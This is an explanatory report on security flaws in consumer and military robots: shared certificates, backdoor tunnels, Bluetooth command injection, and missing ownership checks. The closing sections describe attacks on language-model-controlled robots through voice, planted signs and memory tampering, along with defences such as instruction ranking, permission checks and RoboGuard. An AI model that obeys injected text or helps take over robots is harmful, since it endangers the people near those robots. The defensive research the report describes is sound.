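Each Shark vacuum had a certificate to identify it, but the maker, SharkNinja, did not restrict the certificate to that vacuum. A researcher who publishes as tokay0 found that anyone with one vacuum's certificate could send commands to others in the same Amazon cloud region. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that these commands ran with full administrator rights and could expose camera feeds, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords. A security tester quoted by Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability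 found in Shark robot vacuum*, called the flaw "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure".

The researcher watched one region for 24 hours and saw replies linked to the command feature for about 44% of the serial numbers. This suggests that those vacuums had the feature but doesn't prove that each would have carried out a harmful command. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) notes that he did not test them individually and that there is no public evidence of attacks on customers. The true number of affected vacuums could also be higher, because he watched only one region. He called it "difficult to estimate", as quoted in Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026).

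The researcher says he told SharkNinja about the flaw on 1 March. In July the company promised to fix it by the 10th, and he published after it missed that date. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that SharkNinja later said it had "completely addressed" the flaw, and that the researcher recorded a fix on 20 July. The fix took about 20 weeks, although SharkNinja only had to narrow permissions in its own cloud account, which owners could not do themselves. Until then, Malwarebytes could only advise owners to disable remote control or disconnect the vacuum from Wi-Fi.

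### The service entrance on the mower

Yarbo sells a 90-kilogram robot on tank treads that can mow grass or blow snow. Andreas Makris, a security researcher in Germany, found that it lacked even the identity check that DJI had. According to *CVE-2026-7415* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, the broker inside the robot accepted commands without a login from anyone on the same network. Every robot also had the same administrator password, and if an owner changed it, the next software update restored it. Someone with that password could get into a robot over the internet through a remote-access service that the advisory *CVE-2026-7413* calls undocumented.

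Hollister (2026), a reporter at The Verge, writes in *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower* that Makris used this access from his computer in Germany to interrupt a robot mowing a field in upstate New York and steer it while Hollister watched its video. Hollister does not say whether the robot's owner had agreed. Hollister then visited homes in California whose locations and Wi-Fi passwords Makris had obtained, and one owner confirmed that the passwords were his.

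At another house, with the owner's permission, Hollister, the reporter, lay down in front of a mower. Makris drove it in reverse, with the blades off, until its treads climbed onto Hollister's chest. The test showed that someone nearly 6,000 miles away could drive the mower into a person and that nothing on board prevented it. It didn't show how the mower would have behaved with its blades turning.

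Makris also said that after someone pressed the red emergency stop, he could release it with another command. Hollister reports no test of this. If Makris is right, the button does not stay engaged as a factory emergency stop must, so it would not protect someone clearing a jammed blade.

The number of robots at risk is uncertain. Makris was tracking over 11,000 worldwide, but a column carried by the radio station WFMD puts the number currently affected at roughly 6,000. Some of the others may have been offline.

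Yarbo's customer support at first defended the access as a safe feature that only its engineers would use to diagnose problems. A day after Makris published, the company's co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann accepted that the core findings were accurate. He said Yarbo had temporarily disabled the relevant remote tunnels and reset the shared passwords (Yarbo, 2026). Later updates added the checks that the second broker in Ana's example makes. They gave each robot its own certificate, replaced permanent credentials with short-lived ones, and limited users to robots they own or have permission to use.

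### A companion whose memory is on a server

Energize Lab's Eiliko is a small companion robot that holds spoken conversations. It sends the owner's speech to servers in Beijing, where a language model writes a reply that the servers return in a synthetic voice. Azdoufal bought one and found that some of these servers required no login, according to Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats*.

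TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) describes how The Verge tested Azdoufal's access on a reporter's newly bought robot. Azdoufal obtained a transcript within minutes of a conversation, then altered the robot's memory remotely. The robot then told the reporter that their parents had died in a car accident and, in a later test, gave sexually explicit commands. Some protections still worked, and the robot advised against getting into a stranger's car.

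Azdoufal did this by changing records on the server, without needing to send the robot a movement command. When the owner asked an ordinary question, the answer was based on the altered records. Those records can change what the robot does, so they are a command channel and need the same ownership checks as a "start" button. The owner would have no obvious sign that anyone had edited them.

Energize Lab has not confirmed the counts, which come from Azdoufal and The Verge. TechSpot reports 13 million conversations, while Cybernews, which worked from Azdoufal's own report, gives 8.3 million. Both report more than 31,000 children's profiles. The Verge tried for more than a month to reach the company, including through ten email addresses, and got no answer, according to *Исследователь взломал систему роботов Eiliko, получив доступ к 13 млн разговоров* (2026). Cybernews advised owners to consider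 switching off cloud conversations until the company fixes the flaws.

### IOActive in 2017 and 2026

Other robot makers had made these mistakes earlier. In 2017, IOActive examined over a dozen robots, including home and industrial models, and found nearly 50 vulnerabilities. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) compares that survey with a new one, made with the Spanish company Alias Robotics. The new survey found 38 vulnerabilities in only three consumer robots and rated 16 of them critical.

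- **Hookii Neomow, a lawn mower.** All units shared the same built-in login. From one mower the testers reached the maker's broker, counted 267 connected robots and confirmed that they could command any of them.
- **Hypershell X, a powered exoskeleton.** It accepted 177 Bluetooth commands, some of them for its motors, from up to 70 metres away without pairing.
- **HOBOT S7 Pro, a window cleaner.** It accepted software updates without checking a signature, and the testers found that someone could turn off its suction while it was working.

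The figures work out to about four vulnerabilities per robot in 2017 and 13 in 2026, but they don't establish that robots became less secure, because the products were different and an AI agent did much of the searching in 2026. The agent started with only a product's name and access to the robot. People guided it and stepped in when a test reached a maker's cloud.

IOActive concludes that the scarcity of expertise no longer protects robots. Azdoufal's discovery supports this, since he reached thousands of vacuums with a coding assistant while trying to do something else. The three-robot study is weaker evidence, because experts supervised the agent and both companies work in robot security. It is more telling that testers in both years found services without logins and unsigned software updates.

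Makers can build more secure robots at consumer prices. The Verge reports that South Korean agencies examined robot vacuums in 2025 and found flaws in models from Dreame, Ecovacs and Narwal, while Samsung's and LG's models scored highly.

Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a database, launched in December 2026, in which only 127 of 255 robot vulnerabilities had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of those in AI software. Some makers may have fixed vulnerabilities without announcing it, but others don't want to receive reports of them. Hypershell, for example, told the testers that it was not pursuing outside security research.

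Researchers therefore face an awkward choice about whether to publish a fault before the maker has fixed it. Makris published before Yarbo had a fix because he had found no security contact and the company had dismissed his warning. Yarbo announced repairs the next day. SharkNinja had over four months of private warning and finished its repairs about a week after publication. Publicity evidently helped in both cases, but potential intruders also learned of faults that owners could not repair.

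### Why makers want a way in

Yarbo first planned to keep its remote access and protect it better. Its spokespeople argued that removing it would slow down help with safety and connection problems, especially when nobody could inspect the robot in person (Hollister, 2026, *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*). This is a fair argument, since an owner can't easily send a 90-kilogram machine back for repair.

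Access to a whole fleet also lets a maker correct a dangerous fault quickly. If a mower's blades failed to stop, its maker might need to update every robot, as Waymo did with its cars. After Makris's report, Yarbo owners who had disconnected their mowers as a precaution had to reconnect them to get the security update.

Owners object first that standing remote access stays open even when nobody is repairing anything. If a mower needs two hours of remote help a year, standing access leaves it reachable for the other 8,758 as well. Matt Petach, the retired network engineer whose mower ran onto Hollister, keeps it on a separate guest network and says people should treat such gadgets as hostile.

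The maker may also use its access against the owner. daily.dev's *The Day My Smart Vacuum Turned Against Me* summarises an engineer's claim that the maker remotely disabled his vacuum after he blocked it from reporting to the company's servers. This is his account alone, without the maker's reply. He got the vacuum working offline, so it evidently didn't need the cloud to clean.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating software updates and remote login as one channel. Recalls and safety fixes need updates, which a maker can sign and send in the same form to every robot. Diagnosis may need a technician to log in to one robot and try things whose results nobody can predict. A maker can therefore keep the update channel open without keeping a permanent login.

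### A vacuum that serves both

Suppose Ana buys a new vacuum whose maker accepts this distinction.

1. At the factory, the vacuum creates its own private key, and the maker records the matching public key with its serial number. A key stolen from this vacuum is useless for commanding any other.
2. During setup, Ana presses a button on the vacuum while holding her phone nearby. The vacuum and the broker both record her as its owner.
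3. The broker checks that record before it passes on a command or a report. Other servers make the same check before they release anything secret. Unitree, a maker of walking robots, added this check to its cloud key service only in July 2026.
4. If the vacuum breaks, a technician asks for access and Ana presses the button again. The vacuum accepts that technician for one hour, keeps a log she can read, and ends the session by its own clock.
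5. If the maker's servers go down, Ana's phone can still start, stop and dock the vacuum over her own Wi-Fi or Bluetooth.

The button matters because an approval that exists only in the cloud gives no protection if an intruder controls the cloud. For the same reason, Ana's phone could sign each command and the vacuum could check the signature. A compromised broker could then delay or lose her commands, but it couldn't forge new ones. However, Ana has to be at home to press the button when she approves a repair or replaces a lost phone, and some owners will find it hard to reach.

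Local control needs checks too, as the Bluetooth test on the Ecovacs vacuum showed. Yarbo's robots already allowed some local control, since owners who disconnected them in May could still steer them by phone over Bluetooth, according to Origo's *Tízezernél is több fűnyírót irányíthatnak távolról a hackerek* (2026). An Eiliko could not hold a conversation without a server unless the maker gave it a language model small enough to run on board.

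Yarbo has since moved towards requiring owners' consent for remote access. Kohlmann promised that the remote tunnel would be absent unless an owner chose to install it, and that it would work only once. He also said that each robot would have its own administrator password, which Yarbo would not give to the owner. This keeps intruders out but also prevents owners from confirming that the tunnel is gone. Kohlmann suggested that Makris might be able to check, and an independent tester's findings would be better evidence than Yarbo's promise.

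Requiring the owner's consent is hardest to defend when a robot endangers other people. If a mower's blades might not stop near a child, the maker has good reason to disable them even if the owner ignores every warning. But the engineer with the vacuum complained about this same power. A maker could limit it to signed updates that turn off the dangerous part, tell the owner why, and leave the robot able to drive back to its dock.

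## Robot dogs and humanoids, 2025 to 2026

Strangers have gained access to walking robots through much the same faults as in vacuums and mowers. Andreas Makris, who remotely drove the Yarbo mower from Germany, had earlier worked with Kevin Finisterre to examine robot dogs made by the Chinese company Unitree. Universities, police forces, hobbyists and security researchers can afford Unitree's robots. Between March 2025 and August 2026, researchers published a series of flaws in them, and almost every flaw involved a different missing check.

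### Four extra channels

A walking robot usually comes with a handheld controller and a phone app. It can also have channels that its owner uses once and forgets, or never learns about.

| Channel | Purpose | What the robot should check |
|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth setup | Gives a new robot the name and password of the owner's Wi-Fi | Whether the phone belongs to this robot's owner |
| On-board Wi-Fi | Connects a phone or tablet directly to the robot, for example outdoors | Who has signed in, and whether someone else is in control |
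| Maker's tunnel | Lets a technician log in over the internet | Whether the owner has agreed to this session |
| Developer interface | Lets a buyer's own programs move the robot | Which program is calling and what it may order |

A new robot has no keyboard for entering a Wi-Fi password, so the owner's phone sends it over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. The owner needs this link for a minute or two, but the robot may accept Bluetooth connections for as long as it is switched on. Some robots also take spoken orders through an AI model, and researchers have taken over one robot this way.

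A flaw in any of these channels is most serious if it gives an intruder *root access*, which is full administrator control of a computer. The intruder can then replace the programs that check every other command.

### Why the body matters

An intruder can use a robot vacuum to spy on its owner but can hardly injure anyone with it. Kinetic energy, the energy a robot has because it is moving, gives a rough way to compare how badly different robots could injure someone.

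energy in joules = ½ × mass in kg × (speed in metres per second)²

| Robot | Approximate mass and speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | 4 kg at 0.3 m/s | 0.2 joules |
| Unitree G1 humanoid | 35 kg at 2 m/s | 70 joules |
| Unitree B2 robot dog | 60 kg at 6 m/s | 1,080 joules |

These figures don't predict injuries, which also depend on what part of the robot hits what part of a person. They also leave out falls and blows from the G1's arms, which can strike while the robot stands still. If the G1's centre of mass drops 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 240 joules, more than three times its kinetic energy when walking. An intruder who could only cut the motors could therefore still hurt someone standing next to the robot.

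Software limits on speed and force may not stop an attacker who has root access. Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) explains that a single computer in the G1 controls the motors, camera and speaker, so root access compromises the whole robot. An attacker would find it harder to disable a limit built into separate motor electronics or a stop circuit that doesn't pass through that computer.

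### The tunnel in the Go1

In March 2025, Makris and Finisterre reported that the Go1, a robot dog Unitree launched in 2021, contained an undocumented remote-access service. When a Go1 connected to the internet, it opened a tunnel to a server run by another company. Anyone with the right management key could list the connected robots and log in to them, using the default password if the owner had not changed it. The list had grown to over 1,900 robots, some of them on university networks.

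Connecting through the tunnel required a key but not the owner's consent. The same key worked for every robot, and no owner had it. Unitree said that hackers had obtained the key illegally. It changed the key, shut down the tunnel service and said that its newer robots did not use it. The shutdown protected every Go1 at once, including those whose owners had never heard of the tunnel.

Makris and Finisterre called the tunnel a backdoor, a word that suggests Unitree meant to keep secret access. It could also have been a support tool, like the one Yarbo defended, that somebody forgot to remove, though the remedy for an owner would be the same. Makris told IEEE Spectrum (*Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, 2025) that he did not know whether such faults were deliberate or careless, and that he thought both equally bad.

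### UniPwn and the shared key

On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre published UniPwn, a set of flaws in the Bluetooth setup of Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) lists all four models as sharing common firmware, the basic software built into a machine, so one mistake in it affected both the dogs and the humanoids.

The robots encrypted their setup messages and tried to check that the sender was the owner. But every robot used the same keys, which Makris had already published in July, so a correctly encrypted message could have come from anyone. The robots also didn't treat the Wi-Fi name and password as ordinary text, so an intruder could put commands in them that the robot would run with root access.

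BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* gives the four flaws severity scores between 4.7 and 8.2 out of 10. Each score rates one flaw by itself, but together the flaws gave anyone within Bluetooth range complete control of the robot, so an owner who read only the lowest score could underestimate the danger.

To fix this, a maker can give each robot its own key and have it accept new Wi-Fi settings only for a few minutes after someone presses a button on its body. The robot should also never run any part of those settings as a command. The first two changes keep strangers out, and the third limits what they can do if they get in.

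Makris and Finisterre had first contacted Unitree in May. According to IEEE Spectrum, the company stopped answering in July after little progress. On 29 September, nine days after publication, Unitree announced on LinkedIn that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. The company did not say in the statement which flaws remained.

The researchers also said that an infected robot could find other Unitree robots within range and take them over without human help. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot, so spread between robots remained a prediction in 2025. Makris was worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2. He said he had tried to warn them before publication and got no reply.

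### Programs and updates on the Go2

In early 2026, researchers published flaws in how the Go2 handled programs written by users. Its phone app lets owners write short programs, such as a sequence of steps and turns, and send them to the robot. The Go2 ran these programs with root access and did not check who had sent a program over DDS, its internal messaging system, or whether anyone had altered it since the owner wrote it.

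A program that makes a robot dog turn in a circle doesn't need root access. The robot could run it in a sandbox that allows only a fixed list of movements, so a malicious program could only make the dog perform those movements. The robot should also accept programs only from phones its owner has approved.

A separate flaw affected software updates. Austin Hackers Anonymous, a group in Texas, filed it on 27 February 2026 as NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026). Unitree encrypted its updates, but outsiders could recover the key and produce an altered update that the robot would trust. Encryption was the wrong protection because a robot that can decrypt an update must hold the key, and anyone who takes the robot apart may find it. A digital signature avoids this problem because the robot needs only the public key.

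It is unclear which releases fix these Go2 flaws. The update flaw is the most awkward to fix because the corrected software has to reach each robot through the same update channel.

### UniBLEed and the missing ownership check

On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, which describes two ways to gain root access to the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's G1 humanoid that the company lists separately from the ordinary G1. He reproduced the flaws on four robots running firmware versions 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. Nobody has confirmed whether they affect other Unitree models.

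The first way to break into a robot is over a network. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) describes a bridge that passed network messages to the robot's internal programs without requiring a login. One of those programs accepted uploads without restricting where they were saved. An intruder on the same network could combine these weaknesses with a poorly protected key to take over the robot.

The second attack starts over Bluetooth. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) classes the flaw as missing authentication, because the robot answered the first setup message from any nearby device without pairing. The later steps required a key, and this time each robot had its own. But Unitree's cloud service gave a robot's key to any valid Unitree account without checking that the account owned the robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

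This is the same gap that let Ana start Tomás's vacuum in the earlier example. The G1's separate key should have fixed the shared-key problem that UniPwn exposed, but the missing ownership check undid much of the benefit.

Laflamme also made the takeover spread without human help, so that one compromised G1 attacked another within Bluetooth range. He tested this on two robots in one room, which doesn't show how fast an infection would spread through a building with walls, radio interference and robots on different firmware. If every infected robot infected one more every ten minutes, one infected robot could lead to 64 within an hour, but only in a place with that many G1s close together, such as a factory or a trade fair.

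Unitree added the ownership check to its server in July, before Laflamme published. He said this stopped his demonstration from working as described. An intruder now needs access to the account linked to the robot, or a key obtained before the fix. Those older keys will work until Unitree replaces the keys in the robots.

The on-board flaws needed new firmware. In late August The Hacker News found no confirmed fix, and on 2 September Xakep was still unsure whether owners could get the patches. Modern Robotics & A.I. later wrote that Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked this himself. Unitree paid him $6,700 in rewards, and he praised its security team for responding quickly. This was a clear improvement on 2025, when Unitree stopped answering Makris and Finisterre, but an independent test of the new firmware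 would still be useful.

### Data leaving the G1

*Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (Piacente, 2026) reports that a team from Alias Robotics, the Spanish security company that worked with IOActive on consumer robots, found the G1 sending the state of its services to outside servers every five minutes without notifying the operator. The company's founder, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, led the team. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), a security assessment of the G1, similarly found that the robot collected data without explicit consent or any means of notifying the user.

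The evidence is strongest that the robots report data on their own condition, which a maker can use to spot failing parts. IEEE Spectrum says only that the data sent to servers in China could include sound, pictures and maps of the surroundings. That possibility gives a police station with such a robot good reason to check what it sends.

Mayoral-Vilches's company, Alias Robotics, sells robot security, so it gains from alarming findings. Its *Our research on humanoid robot security made it to the U.S. Senate* quotes testimony by Damion Shelton, co-founder of Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker that competes with Unitree. Shelton cited the G1's security flaw and its "phone home" reports as risks of buying Chinese robots. These commercial interests don't make the measurements wrong, and others can repeat them by recording the robot's network traffic.

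The assessment also examined how the robot could be used to attack other computers. The team ran an AI agent on a G1 and had it map Unitree's cloud servers and prepare an attack on them. This shows that a compromised robot can be useful even to an intruder who doesn't want to move it. A humanoid in an office is a mobile computer with a camera and a microphone, connected to the office network.

Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to keep these robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. He told IEEE Spectrum that this takes skill: "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." Isolation can stop the robots from sending reports, but it can also stop updates. Owners of Yarbo mowers faced the same dilemma when they disconnected them. A maker could solve this problem by listing what the robot sends and letting the owner turn off everything except updates.

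### Locked out of the Vision 60

Ghost Robotics, an American company, makes the Vision 60, a rugged robot dog that armed forces and security teams use. Two Spanish advisories show that military customers can't assume their robots check commands any better than household robots do.

INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), published that October, covers version 0.27.2 of the robot dog. The robot and its operator's tablet communicated without authentication or encryption, using a format based on the drone protocol MAVLink. Someone who recorded genuine traffic could imitate the tablet and send the robot any valid command over Wi-Fi or a mobile network. INCIBE scored this flaw 9.2 out of 10 for severity. The robot also gave a network connection to any device plugged into its ports, and its app contained login details for the robot.

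The second advisory, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), followed nine months later and covers version 5.5.0 of the app. It describes three flaws that affect the rightful operator in different ways.

| Missing check | What an intruder could do | What the operator would notice |
|---|---|---|
| No login for the control page on the robot's internal Wi-Fi | Watch the cameras, steer, and trigger the emergency stop | The robot moving or stopping unexpectedly |
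| No check that a session has only one genuine user | Join a live session, watch video and send some commands | Perhaps nothing, because the session continues |
| No proof that messages come from the operator unaltered | Disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control | A controller that no longer works |

The last flaw is the most serious for keeping a robot under control. The robot still has a commander, unlike in an ordinary lost link, so it may not start its lost-link behaviour.

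The operator's stop command could fail along with the other commands. A physical button on the body would still work if someone could reach it, but walking up to a 50-kilogram robot that a stranger is steering would be risky. A separate radio used only for stopping, with its own key, would let the operator make the robot sit down from a safe distance.

INCIBE reported no solution for either set of flaws. In December, Modern Robotics & A.I. found that INCIBE's entry for the 2026 set still listed none. Ghost Robotics may have helped its military customers privately, for instance by adding encrypted radios.

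### Spot's separate credentials

Boston Dynamics gives each Spot its own Wi-Fi and administrator passwords at the factory and prints them on a label inside the battery compartment. To command the robot, a program must sign in as a user, and Spot then issues it a token that expires. Someone who learns one Spot's passwords can't use them on another, whereas a published UniPwn key gave access to every affected Unitree robot within range.

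Anyone who can remove the battery can read the label, so an owner should change the passwords before putting the robot to work. Separate credentials can also leak from wherever they are stored. The G1 EDU had its own key in 2026, but Unitree's server disclosed it.

Spot's lease adds protection that the Vision 60 app seems to have lacked. An intruder with a valid login could still take the lease by force, but the rightful operator would find out.

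None of this shows that Spot has fewer undiscovered flaws. Mayoral-Vilches says researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are available and affordable. Alias Robotics puts the US price of Unitree's humanoid at under $20,000, while Spot went on sale at about $75,000. Spot's list of known flaws may be short partly because fewer outsiders can afford to take one apart.

### Counting the known flaws

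On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, opened the public database mentioned earlier, which lists flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. The security company VicOne helped build it. Modern Robotics & A.I. presents the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

Of 1,134 records that the group assessed, an intruder could exploit 897, or 79.1%, over a network or from nearby, for example by Bluetooth. Only eight required touching the hardware. The figures for the 255 records that concern robots specifically are:

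- **167 records, or 65.5%,** describe flaws that someone could exploit over a network without a login and without any action by the user.
- **127 records, or 49.8%,** have a confirmed fix.
- **81 records, or 31.8%,** could have serious effects on physical safety, in the group's own judgement.

The worst records are those that a stranger can exploit without a login and that nobody has confirmed as fixed. The published totals don't include a count of these, but there can be at most 128, the number of records without a confirmed fix.

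smallest possible overlap = 167 + 128 − 255 = 40

The true number therefore lies between 40 and 128. Even the lower figure is a lot of doors that may still be open.

The percentages describe published flaws and are weak evidence of how many robots are at risk. A record may cover a single laboratory machine or a whole product line. Flaws that nobody has found or reported are missing, and cheap robots are probably over-represented for the reason Mayoral-Vilches gives. The figures suggest that people who look for flaws in robots mostly find them in the connections and seldom need to open the case, but they don't show that two-thirds of robots are open to strangers.

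### Remote operators in the home

Some makers of home humanoids let a stranger control the robot remotely as part of the service. 1X, a company founded in Norway and now based in California, began taking orders in October 2025 for a humanoid called NEO. It costs $20,000, weighs about 30 kilograms, and is supposed to tidy rooms, fetch things and load the dishwasher. If NEO can't do a chore by itself, the owner can book a session with one of 1X's operators. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset, sees through the robot's cameras and moves its arms with hand controllers.

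This is teleoperation in the narrow sense, unlike the advice that Waymo's agents give. The robot's own software still has to keep it balanced. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried NEO before the launch, a person operated it for every chore she saw. NEO took more than a minute to bring a bottle of water from a nearby fridge and about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

1X uses recordings from these sessions to train the AI model that is supposed to take over the chores. Owners therefore pay for a robot whose abilities depend partly on their letting the company see inside their homes. At launch, 1X described several ways for owners to limit this access.

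| The owner's power | What 1X promised | What would make it dependable |
|---|---|---|
| To see | Lights on the robot's head show when a person is operating it | Wiring that turns on the light whenever a remote session is open |
| To refuse | No operator connects without the owner's approval | A robot that checks the approval itself instead of relying on the cloud |
| To set limits | The owner can put rooms out of bounds and have people blurred in the video | Software that blurs the pictures before they leave the robot |

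As with Ana's vacuum, these protections should not depend on the maker's servers alone. An operator's account should also give access only to the robot an owner has booked, and only for the booked time. Someone who stole the account's password would then have access to one robot for an hour instead of the whole fleet.

Owners also need a way to end a session at once, by voice, by phone or with a button on the robot. The robot should obey without waiting for the maker's server. It should disconnect the operator first, then put down what it is holding and sit or kneel, because simply cutting the motors could make it fall on a child or drop a glass. A robot in a kitchen usually has time to do this.

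The owner's approval doesn't cover everyone in the home. A visitor, a cleaner or a teenager may not know that someone is watching them remotely through the robot. The light helps only if they know what it means, so a spoken announcement at the start of each session would be better. Only the owner should be able to start a session, but anyone in the room should be able to end it, just as anyone can press a stop button.

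Remote operators are also expensive, because each can control only one robot at a time. Suppose 10,000 owners each book one hour a week.

average number of operators working at once = 10,000 ÷ 168 hours in a week = about 60

The company would need at least 250 operators working 40 hours a week, and many more if most owners wanted the dishes done at the same time each evening. It could hire them where wages are lower, as Waymo has done with some of its agents, but owners may be less comfortable with an overseas operator seeing their bedroom than with one seeing a road. Handing more of the chores to the AI model is cheaper in the long run.

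## AI models as a source of commands, 2022 to 2026

When an AI model takes over a humanoid's chores from a remote operator, it also replaces the operator as a source of commands. The operator had an account and a booked session, but the model works from whatever the robot's microphones and cameras pick up, so anyone who speaks near the robot or leaves writing in its view may be able to instruct it.

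### From a request to the motors

In 2022, Google researchers connected a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to a mobile robot with one arm. The robot had a list of skills, such as finding a sponge or going to a table. The model estimated how useful each skill would be for a request, and a second program estimated how likely the skill was to work from where the robot stood. The system multiplied the two estimates, and the robot carried out the skill with the highest result. The system then repeated the calculation.

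Suppose somebody reports a spilled drink, and there is no sponge in view. The numbers are illustrative.

pick up a sponge = 0.6 useful × 0.1 likely to work = 0.06

find a sponge = 0.3 useful × 0.9 likely to work = 0.27

The robot looks for a sponge first, although picking one up would be more useful.

Later planners write several steps at once. If a nurse asks a hospital robot to take a box to Ward 3, speech recognition turns her words into text. The model receives the text with a map and a list of skills, and writes a plan such as "go to Ward 3, open the drawer". An ordinary program carries out each skill, and a low-level controller adjusts the motors many times a second. The model can only choose skills from the list, so a designer can limit the harm it could cause by keeping the list short.

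*Vision-language-action models* take in camera images and a request and output movements directly, without such a list, for instance as joint positions for the next second or two. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) judged in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* that these models still fell well short of what consumer products need. The models are spreading anyway. *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), Hugging Face's announcement of a new version of its free robot software, lists several that the version adds, including one small enough to run in real time on a modest graphics processor.

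The form of a model's output matters for security because a program can check a named command, such as "open the drawer", against a list of permissions. It can check much less about a row of joint angles, since nearly the same arm movement might hand someone a cup of tea or pour it over them. Designers can regain some of this protection by having a planner choose a named task and checking that it is permitted before a second model turns it into joint angles.

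### Voices, signs and screens

A fleet manager's order can carry a signature, but a spoken request is converted to plain text, usually with no reliable record of who spoke. The robot's camera may also pick up a printed sign or text on a screen, and the model can treat the words as an instruction even though nobody has checked who wrote them. Encrypting the robot's connections doesn't prevent this, because the words enter through its own sensors.

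Researchers have repeatedly made robots controlled by language models act against their rules. At a security contest in Shanghai in 2025, a team took over a Unitree humanoid by voice. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a demonstration in which an expert from the security company Darknavy took control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its handheld controller, then rushed at a reporter, swinging its fist.

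Surve and colleagues found that attacks on the interface between people and humanoid robots were well documented, but that there were few practical, validated protections. They recommend that a robot accept instructions through this interface only within an authenticated session.

A robot could instead try to recognise voices. If its voice check wrongly accepted one stranger in 100, and 300 strangers spoke to it each day in a hospital corridor, it would wrongly accept three of them a day on average.

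strangers accepted by mistake = 300 × 1% = 3 a day

Voice recognition can misidentify a speaker even when nobody plays a recording or uses a synthetic voice. It is good enough for choosing which language to answer in, but a robot that carries medicines needs a more reliable check. A nurse could sign in with a badge or tablet and confirm risky tasks on the screen, which should show exactly what the robot is about to do. Without that confirmation, the robot might attribute to the nurse words spoken by the person standing next to her.

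Some requests don't require authentication. Anyone should be able to tell a robot to stop, and it can tell any visitor the way to the lifts.

### Ranking the sources

Even when a robot knows who gave each instruction, it needs a rule for which to follow when they conflict. A hospital might put the maker's safety limits first, then its own rules, then signed-in staff, then patients and visitors. Text the robot reads through its camera would have no authority, though the robot could still use it as information, for example to find a room number.

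OpenAI researchers proposed a similar ranking for chatbots in 2024. They trained a language model to put a developer's instructions above a user's and to rank text from web pages and other tools lowest. This training makes a model less likely to obey instructions on a poster. But the ranking is a tendency learned from examples, and an unusual input may still bypass it.

Software outside the model can label each input with its source, and the model can't change those labels. The labels help less once the model has combined the inputs into a plan, because they don't show which input led to which step. A safer check is whether the signed-in person has permission to order the step herself, regardless of the model's reasons for it.

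### A delivery that the permission check refuses

Leila, a nurse on Ward 3, signs in and asks the robot to bring a box of medicines from the pharmacy to her ward. When the robot arrives, the ward door is closed, and a notice on it directs deliveries to main reception. The notice is genuine but meant for couriers with parcels. The model applies it to the medicines and changes the plan.

| Step in the plan | Permission that applies | Result |
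|---|---|---|
| Collect the box from the pharmacy | Leila may order medicines for Ward 3 | Allowed |
| Drive to Ward 3 | Leila may send the robot there | Allowed |
| Drive to main reception | Any member of staff may send the robot there | Allowed |
| Unlock the medicine drawer at reception | Leila has none | Refused |

The model would not flag any of this as suspicious, because the request was polite, the notice was plausible and reception is a safe place to park. The permission check is an ordinary program that never reads the notice. It looks up the person, the skill and the place, finds no match, and leaves the drawer locked. The robot then messages Leila, who can open the ward door.

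If the ward really had moved its deliveries to reception, this would be a false refusal and would delay Leila by a few minutes. Someone with the authority could then add the permission. The model must not be able to add the permission itself or operate the lock another way, because it could then bypass the check.

Permissions don't cover everything. Leila may send the robot anywhere on her ward, including to a spot in front of the fire exit.

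### Checking the plan

*RoboGuard*, which Ravichandran and colleagues built, checks a plan for danger before the robot carries it out. A designer first gives it some general rules, such as not harming people, and a description of the robot's skills. It then works in two stages.

In the first stage, a second language model turns the general rules into specific ones for the robot's surroundings. It reads the robot's current map, which lists places, objects and the paths between them. It does not receive the user's request, so the request can't influence the rules it writes. If the map shows a fire exit beside region 2, the model might write "never wait in region 2". It writes these rules in *temporal logic*, a notation for what must never happen or must happen in a certain order. A plan has to satisfy all of them.

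safe = rule 1 and rule 2 and … and rule n

The second stage uses no language model. A program checks the plan step by step to see whether it would leave the robot in a permitted state. If so, the robot carries out the plan. If not, RoboGuard produces a plan that satisfies the rules. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a survey, praises this method for changing an unsafe plan as little as possible so that the robot can continue its task. But the algorithm that Ravichandran and colleagues published returns either the proposed plan or the safety rules alone.

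Researchers tested RoboGuard in simulation and on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot, in and around an office building. The planner used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. They focused on deliberate attempts to make the planner produce harmful plans, because these are a harder test than ordinary mistakes. RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to under 2.5%, and they report no loss of performance on safe plans.

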